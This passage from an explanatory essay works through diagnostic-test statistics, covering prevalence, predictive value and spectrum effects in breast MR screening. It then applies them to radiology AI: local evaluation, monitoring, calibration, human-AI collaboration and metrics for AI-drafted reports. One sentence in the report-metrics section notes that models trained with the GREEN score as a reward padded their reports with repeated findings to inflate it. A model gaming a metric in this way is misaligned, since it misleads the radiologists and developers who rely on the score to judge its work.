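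*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 primer, still presents sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes and mentions the exceptions only in a parenthesis. This is a reasonable way to teach the definitions, but it can mislead a doctor who applies a figure measured in a surgical clinic to a screening program.

Langlotz's simulation lowers prevalence from 41% to 0.25%. As a very rough estimate, the average effect in the 23 meta-analyses would add 4 to 20 percentage points to his 74% specificity. Another reason to expect higher specificity is that every woman in his "Benign" column had a lesion that had already looked suspicious enough for surgery, whereas most women at a screening clinic have nothing that a radiologist could mistake for cancer.

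### MR imaging as a screening test

Christiane Kuhl of RWTH Aachen University in Germany and her colleagues have since tried what Langlotz could only simulate. They offered MR imaging to 2,120 women aged 40 to 70 who had normal mammograms and a lifetime breast cancer risk below 15%. MR imaging found 60 additional cancers, 40 of them invasive, and no woman developed a palpable cancer that the scans had missed, according to RSNA's *Screening MRI Benefits Women at Average Risk of Breast Cancer* (2017). Specificity was 97.1%, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast MRI benefits women across all risk categories*. The doctors sent 4.4% of cases for biopsy, and 35.7% of those proved to be cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *MRI Improves Breast Cancer Detection in Women at Average Risk*.

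The Dutch DENSE trial offered MR imaging to women aged 50 to 75 who had normal mammograms but extremely dense breasts, in which tumors are hard to see on a mammogram. *Supplemental MRI Screening for Women with Extremely Dense Breast Tissue* (2019) reported the first-round results. For every 1,000 scans, MR imaging found 16.5 cancers and produced 79.8 false positives, and another 0.8 cancers were diagnosed before the next round. Those figures imply a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 92%. Of the women recalled for more tests, 17.4% had cancer.

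Two years later, 3,436 of the women had a second scan. *Supplemental Breast MRI for Women with Extremely Dense Breasts* (Veenhuizen, de Lange and colleagues, 2021) reports only 26.3 false alarms per 1,000, a specificity of about 97%. Part of the improvement came from having the earlier scans for comparison, according to a researcher quoted in The ASCO Post's *Prediction Models May Reduce False Positives in Women With Dense Breasts*. Yet the share of recalled women who had cancer barely changed, at 18%. The first round had already removed many of the cancers, so the number found also fell by about two thirds, to 5.8 per 1,000. This illustrates Langlotz's point about prevalence, because the test became more specific but a positive result was no more likely to mean cancer.

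The table below shows the simulation rerun with these figures, keeping his 96% sensitivity but changing the specificity. The last column also replaces his prevalence of 0.25% with 1.55%, the rate at which MR imaging found cancers in Kuhl's study.

| Specificity | False alarms among Langlotz's 20,000 healthy women | Chance of cancer after a positive scan, if 0.25% have it | The same, if 1.55% have it |
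|---|---|---|---|
| 74% (Langlotz's table) | 5,200 | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| 92% (DENSE, first round) | 1,600 | 2.9% | 16% |
| 97% (Kuhl; DENSE, second round) | 600 | 7.4% | 34% |

Raising the specificity to 97% removes 4,600 false alarms and makes a positive result about eight times as informative as Langlotz calculated. But the chance that a positive result is correct is then only 7%, far below the 36% in Kuhl's study, and most of the remaining gap comes from prevalence. MR imaging finds more cancer in apparently healthy women than the 2.5 per 1,000 he assumed. A first scan also finds tumors that have built up over several years, as well as some early ones that might never have caused harm. AuntMinnie's *BRAID study shows promise for imaging dense breasts* reports that a shortened MR examination in the British BRAID trial found 17.4 cancers per 1,000 in women with dense breasts and normal mammograms.

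So instead of his 100 biopsies per cancer, there were about three in Kuhl's study and four in DENSE. That removes his main objection to screening with MR imaging, though it does not prove that screening helps. In DENSE, women invited to have MR imaging had significantly fewer cancers appear between screening rounds. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it does not show that screening reduces deaths.

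We can't credit the whole rise in specificity to the spectrum effect, because scanners and radiologists' experience had also changed. Langlotz submitted his article in 2001, while Kuhl's scans date from 2005 to 2013 and the DENSE scans from 2011 to 2016. The women also differed in risk and breast density, and all the women in the two later groups had normal mammograms, while most of Langlotz's patients did not.

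The studies also defined a positive result differently. Kuhl's figures are consistent with counting a false positive only when a biopsy found no cancer, whereas DENSE counted every recall of a woman without cancer. If DENSE had counted only biopsies, its first-round specificity would have been about 95% instead of 92%. The reference standard differed too. A surgeon removed tissue from every woman in Langlotz's table, but healthy women with clear scans don't get biopsies, so the screening studies followed them to see whether a cancer appeared. These studies could therefore count a slow-growing tumor that the scan missed as a true negative.

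It looks unlikely that specificity rose merely because radiologists became stricter about what they called positive. Sensitivity should then have dropped, as principle 4 predicts, but in DENSE it was still about 95%. Sensitivity is less consistent across other screening studies, and Mann, Kuhl and Moy give a range of 81% to 100% in *Contrast-Enhanced MRI for Breast Cancer Screening*.

### Evidence-based radiology

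To avoid this mistake when using published figures, radiologists can follow the routine of evidence-based medicine. They state a precise clinical question, search for studies, appraise them, and apply the results to their own patients. Aspelin (2007), in *Evidence-based medicine meets diagnostic radiology*, adds that doctors must combine evidence with clinical judgment, and should estimate the chance of disease from the patient's history before ordering a test.

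Aspelin illustrates the effect of prevalence with dental X-rays that have 65% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Among 2,000 people, half of whom have cavities, the X-rays detect 650 of the 1,000 with cavities and give 20 false positives, so 97% of positive results are correct. If only 5% of the people have cavities, that share falls to 63%.

Excluding disease requires a highly sensitive test, as in the case of the woman with microcalcifications. Aspelin gets this backwards at the end, recommending a highly specific test to exclude disease. The dental X-ray is 98% specific, yet in the first group, 350 of the 1,330 people with a clear X-ray have cavities.

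For the woman with microcalcifications, the question might be whether she can safely postpone a biopsy after a negative MR scan. A search would ideally find a meta-analysis, because one study with three missed cancers leaves a wide margin of error. Langlotz helped write two meta-analyses. Hrung led the 1999 breast meta-analysis, which found 67% specificity at 95% sensitivity, and the other, from 2001, covered MR imaging of the prostate.

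Pooling studies reduces random error, but the pooled values still describe only the kind of patients studied. The breast meta-analysis covered women with suspicious lesions. If Langlotz had used its figures in his screening simulation, he would have predicted 6,600 false alarms and a 0.7% chance of cancer after a positive scan. That prediction would have been further from what the screening trials found than his original one, despite being based on far more data. Pooling also preserves any flaw that the studies share, such as radiologists knowing the biopsy result when they read the scan.

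A meta-analysis can look for spectrum effects if its studies cover different kinds of patients. Murad and colleagues suggest comparing studies with low, medium and high prevalence or, if there are more than 10 studies, fitting a model that estimates prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together. Of the 92 systematic reviews they examined, only 14 discussed spectrum effects and only seven compared subgroups by prevalence.

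Murad and colleagues advise doctors to compare the prevalence in a study with the prevalence among their own patients, and to treat a large difference as a sign that sensitivity, specificity and the likelihood ratios may all be inaccurate for those patients. The prevalence in Langlotz's study, 41%, is close to that for microcalcifications of moderate suspicion, about 42% of which prove malignant. It is further from the 18% for the lowest grade of suspicion, where MR imaging has the best chance of sparing a woman a biopsy. Even the closer match is imperfect, because his 182 women had several kinds of suspicious lesions and he does not give separate results for microcalcifications.

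## How far do these measures serve for judging AI models?

An AI model that flags suspicious scans is a diagnostic test, so Langlotz's principles apply to it unchanged. The model gives each scan a score, and the manufacturer or the hospital chooses the cutoff above which the model flags it. Moving the cutoff traces an ROC curve, as it does for a radiologist's ratings.

Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a disease that 2% of patients have. Of 1,000 scans, 20 show the disease, and the model flags 19 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which adds 49 false alarms. Only 19 of the 68 flagged scans show disease, a PPV of 28%. The same model gives very different results at other prevalences:

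| Prevalence | True alarms per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans | PPV | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% | 0.95 |

The bottom row is realistic for research but not for most clinics. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) write in *ESR Essentials* that in studies submitted for regulatory approval, about half the patients commonly have the disease, because a rarer disease would require a much larger sample. A hospital that relied on the PPV from such a study would expect one alarm in 20 to be false, but at 2% prevalence nearly three in four would be false.

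"In some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down," Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), because radiologists must check whether every detection is real. Five radiology societies took a similar view in a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, which advises practices to consider predictive values at their own prevalence before AUC, sensitivity or specificity. The American College of Radiology (ACR) now offers a calculator that predicts a commercial model's errors from the prevalence among a practice's own patients. Langlotz recommended much the same calculation in 2003. Spectrum effects can distort both calculations.

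The F1 score in the last column, a common summary in machine learning, combines precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. Klontzas and colleagues strongly prefer it to overall accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease, because it leaves out the true negatives that inflate accuracy. A model that flags nobody has an F1 score of zero. Unlike net benefit, the F1 score always weights a missed case and a false alarm equally.

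### What Langlotz and his colleagues ask for beyond accuracy

In a 2021 article in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, Langlotz and five co-authors proposed a way to regulate diagnostic AI. They reviewed three existing frameworks, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and an international forum of device regulators. In *Improving AI Software for Healthcare Diagnostics*, a summary for policymakers, Larson, Rubin and Langlotz (2021) object that regulators confuse an algorithm with the task it performs. Deciding what counts as pneumonia on a chest X-ray, for example, is a separate job from writing software that applies the definition.

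If two manufacturers define pneumonia differently, nobody can compare their two-by-two tables. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, radiologists proposed scales for the severity of lung damage that ran from 0 to 4, 0 to 6 and 0 to 25, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* (2020). David Larson, a Stanford radiologist, warned that building competing scales into products would risk "hardwiring the chaos". He is the lead author of a proposal to have medical societies write the definitions, with criteria, a full set of categories, instructions for labeling images, and examples and counterexamples.

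Larson and colleagues also want manufacturers to test their software in four phases, as drug companies do:

1. feasibility, on a small test set under ideal conditions
2. capability, in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions
3. effectiveness, in real clinics, with a check at each site that installs the software
4. durability, through monitoring over time

Manufacturers have an interest in flattering results, so independent evaluators would run the software on a common set of images. The software should also signal when it cannot analyze a scan, for instance because the image is too poor. Langlotz's two-by-two table has no place for such a scan. If the software calls it negative, it cannot be distinguished in the table from other negative results.

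Langlotz had already helped to document one reason for checking each site. With Amit Kaushal and Russ Altman, he examined five years of studies that trained deep-learning models for diagnostic tasks. Among the US studies whose location they could identify, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients from nowhere else, according to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020). Thirty-four states contributed no patients. A model trained in a few places may be prone to spectrum effects in others, but the researchers did not show that any model performed worse elsewhere, and their figures describe the models of the late 2010s.

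### Monitoring after deployment

US professional guidance now covers several of the same points. In 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). *ACR's First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The parameter advises practices to set up a group to oversee AI, agree on acceptable performance before testing a model on local data, and monitor the model afterwards. Doctors who use a model are also expected to understand how prevalence affects its performance. ACR states that such documents are educational tools, not inflexible rules. The parameter leaves local testing to the buyers, so it only partly fulfills the 2021 call for independent evaluators.

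ACR runs a monitoring registry named Assess-AI, which covers findings such as brain hemorrhage, pulmonary embolism and neck fracture. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares it with the AI model's output. Practices can follow a model's performance over time and compare it with results from other sites.

The radiologist's report thus becomes the reference standard, although radiologists also miss disease. Suppose that, in the example with 2% prevalence, radiologists report the disease in 18 of the 20 patients who have it, and the model flags the two they miss. The registry would count those two alarms, the model's most useful, as false until somebody reviewed the scans, and the PPV would appear to be 25% instead of 28%. ACR provides a tool for investigating such disagreements, but reviewing them cannot reveal disease that the radiologist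 and the model both missed.

### Thirteen models in practice

Larson and other colleagues published a large local evaluation in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in March 2026. A national radiology practice tested 13 models from one vendor, Aidoc, for 12 clinical tasks on 88,645 examinations. The AI generally had higher sensitivity than the radiologists but lower PPV. A more lenient cutoff alone could produce that pattern.

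Larson's team therefore also measured what the AI added to the radiologists' work. The statement by the five societies defines an enhanced detection rate for this purpose. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, the version that gives the formula, defines the rate as the number of AI-positive examinations missing from the radiologists' reports, divided by the number of reports that mention the disease. Counting only positive cases that the radiologists had missed, the study found relative rates from 4.5% to 60.5%, depending on the model. At the upper end of that range, a model could add more than half as many cases again.

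One of the models looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. *Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology* (Hall, 2026) gives its sensitivity as 85.4% and specificity as 98.9%. But only 0.3% of the patients had a dissection, and the PPV was 21.1%, so about four alarms in five were false. The study also reports a "gain-to-pain ratio" of 0.03 for this model, which compares extra detections with extra false positives. If the ratio is the first number divided by the second, radiologists would have to dismiss about 33 false alarms for each extra dissection found. That could still be worthwhile, because an untreated dissection can kill quickly and a false alarm may require only a second look. But Larson told Hall that radiologists stop trusting a model that produces too many false positives.

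Before the models were used, four radiologists predicted how valuable each would be. They based their predictions on the model's measured accuracy and on their ratings of how tedious the task was, how likely a radiologist was to miss the finding and how much harm a miss could do. They predicted high value for five models, medium for five and low for three. In a later survey, radiologists who had used the models agreed with the predicted category for 10 of the 12 tasks. Guessing among three categories would probably have matched only four or five. But only 54 of 125 radiologists answered, and the survey measured their opinions, not the effect on patients.

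### Drafted reports

Many newer models draft the whole report. Langlotz told Imaging Technology News that a draft saves doctors time and mental effort because they do not have to start with a blank page. A two-by-two table cannot capture a draft's accuracy, because a report can contain a dozen findings, each with a location and a severity, and the draft can get any of them partly right. Specificity has no obvious meaning either, because the list of diseases that a report correctly leaves out is endless.

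Researchers first scored AI-drafted reports by how closely their wording matched a radiologist's report. But writing "left" instead of "right" changes only one word, so it may barely lower the score even though it can affect a patient's care. *RadGraph* (2021) made it possible to compare the content of reports instead. Radiologists marked the clinical entities in 500 reports and the relations between them, and a model trained on these annotations extracts the same information from other reports.

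Langlotz is a co-author of a measure that counts errors directly. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to compare a draft with a radiologist's report and look for six kinds of error:

- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the radiologist's report does not make
- an omitted change since an earlier scan

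*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces a GREEN prompt with the same six categories. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors).

A draft with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.8. Matched findings correspond roughly to true positives in Langlotz's table, missed findings to false negatives, and false findings to false positives. The score does not count true negatives, so it resembles F1.

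Ostmeier and colleagues compared GREEN with six radiologists who had counted the errors in 200 drafts. GREEN's correlation with the radiologists' total counts was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for a score based on RadGraph. The radiologists' correlations with one another ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. For clinically significant errors, GREEN's count differed from a given radiologist's by 1.02 errors on average, while two radiologists' counts differed by 0.83. GREEN was nearly as good as a second radiologist, but the radiologists did not agree very closely with one another.

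Repeating correct findings can also inflate the score. If the draft with a score of 0.8 repeats its four correct findings and the software counts them again, its score rises to 0.89. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, note that when other researchers used GREEN as a training reward, reports grew up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. Their own measure, RadMatch, counts only errors, so padding does not improve the result.

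RadMatch splits both reports into single findings, matches them and grades each difference by its clinical importance, which depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. If the doctor was checking for a pulmonary embolism, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error, even though the finding is normal. Radiologists who checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted.

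Corbière and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Raidium, used RadMatch to compare 23 report-writing models with a fixed template that describes a normal scan whatever the image shows. Several of the chest X-ray models made fewer significant errors than the template, but most of the 13 CT models made more. The template is like Metz's system that labels everybody negative, and a model has to beat it to show that using the image helped.

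A model can make more errors than the template. If a patient has five significant abnormalities, the template misses all five. A model that correctly reports two of them but also reports three others that aren't there makes six errors: three misses and three false findings. This comparison treats misses and false findings of similar clinical importance as equally bad. Under Langlotz's third principle, a doctor who fears missed disease more than false findings might still prefer the model. RadMatch reports the two kinds of error separately.

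Some systems do much better. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) reports that radiologists found about six critical errors per 100 AI drafts and three per 100 original reports. The three reviewers often disagreed. In one case, one saw a critical error, another saw a minor omission, and the third saw nothing to change. Errors in the original reports also affect measures such as GREEN and RadMatch, which treat those reports as the truth. If a draft mentions a tumor that the radiologist overlooked, the tumor counts as a false finding.

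### Stated confidence

Some models give a probability of disease instead of a simple alarm. These probabilities should be calibrated, so that disease is present in about 80% of the scans to which the model assigns 80%. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC do not test this. Suppose two models sort 100 scans into the same two groups but assign different probabilities:

| Group | Scans | Scans with disease | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
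|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less suspicious | 80 | 4 (5%) | 5% | 20% |
| More suspicious | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80% | 99% |

Both models rank the patients in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.875, but only model A is calibrated. Decision thresholds work only if the probabilities are right. For example, a doctor who orders more tests whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10% would test 20 patients with model A and all 100 with model B.

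Klontzas and colleagues suggest checking calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). Lower is better, and model A scores 0.070 against 0.095 for model B. But the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates sick from healthy people. A model that gave every patient a 20% chance of disease would be perfectly calibrated in this group but would score 0.16, worse than model B. Checking calibration alone requires a table or graph of predicted against observed frequencies.

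Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a model is calibrated on a group in which half the patients have the disease, and it assigns a scan a 90% probability. The odds were even before the scan and nine to one after it, so the likelihood ratio is nine. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, the same ratio gives a probability of 16%. A hospital could correct the model's output this way if the likelihood ratio holds for its patients.

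### The doctor and the model together

Langlotz regards calibrated confidence as one source of "trustworthiness", which he distinguishes from trust because AI can be persuasive but wrong. In *Curtis P. Langlotz's responses to interview questions from Tal Behar*, he lists three others: accurate explanations, rigorous oversight when a system moves to a new setting, and randomized trials showing that patients do better.

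He also maintains that people and AI have complementary strengths. "A human plus a machine is better than either one alone," he says in Stanford DBDS's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*, adding that this has been true since he began studying AI in the 1980s. Yet in the interview with Behar he acknowledges that AI alone did better than a physician using AI in recent studies, including one on difficult diagnoses in general medicine and another on radiology. He attributes such results mostly to poor collaboration between people and AI.

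Arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, that a model is right in 95% of cases and a doctor in 85%, and that the model's errors are independent of the doctor's. They disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the model is right in 77% of those. If the doctor settled the disagreements by tossing a coin, the final answer would be right in 90% of cases, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone. To beat the model, the doctor has to recognize when it is wrong, which calibrated probabilities could help the doctor do.

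There is evidence that radiologists and AI models can complement each other. The cardiologist Eric Topol describes a 2019 study of mammograms at New York University, in which averaging a radiologist's probability of cancer with the model's was more accurate than using either one alone. But the study used a formula to average them, and a doctor who sees the model's answer may weigh it differently. The evaluation of the 13 Aidoc models also found cases that only the AI had detected. To calculate the enhanced detection rate, it assumes that the radiologist would accept every correct alarm, so the rate reflects the largest possible gain in detection.

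As models improve, doctors will have fewer model errors to correct. Leading models now score higher than most physicians on structured clinical evaluations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated cases. Langlotz's claim is therefore better read as a goal than as a general rule. Poor collaboration is a plausible explanation for the contrary studies, but if it is used to explain every failure, no study could refute the claim. Researchers can test the claim by changing how doctors and AI work together and measuring the accuracy of the doctor, the model and the pair on the same patients.

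Even an accurate model may not benefit patients, and AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that evidence of benefit is usually missing. Researchers from the MIT Critical Data group propose that manufacturers run trials at several centers after clearance, with at least 2,000 patients. If 2% of 2,000 patients had the disease, that would be about 40 people. If AI raised a radiologist's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, the radiologist would detect about two more cases, too few to distinguish from chance.
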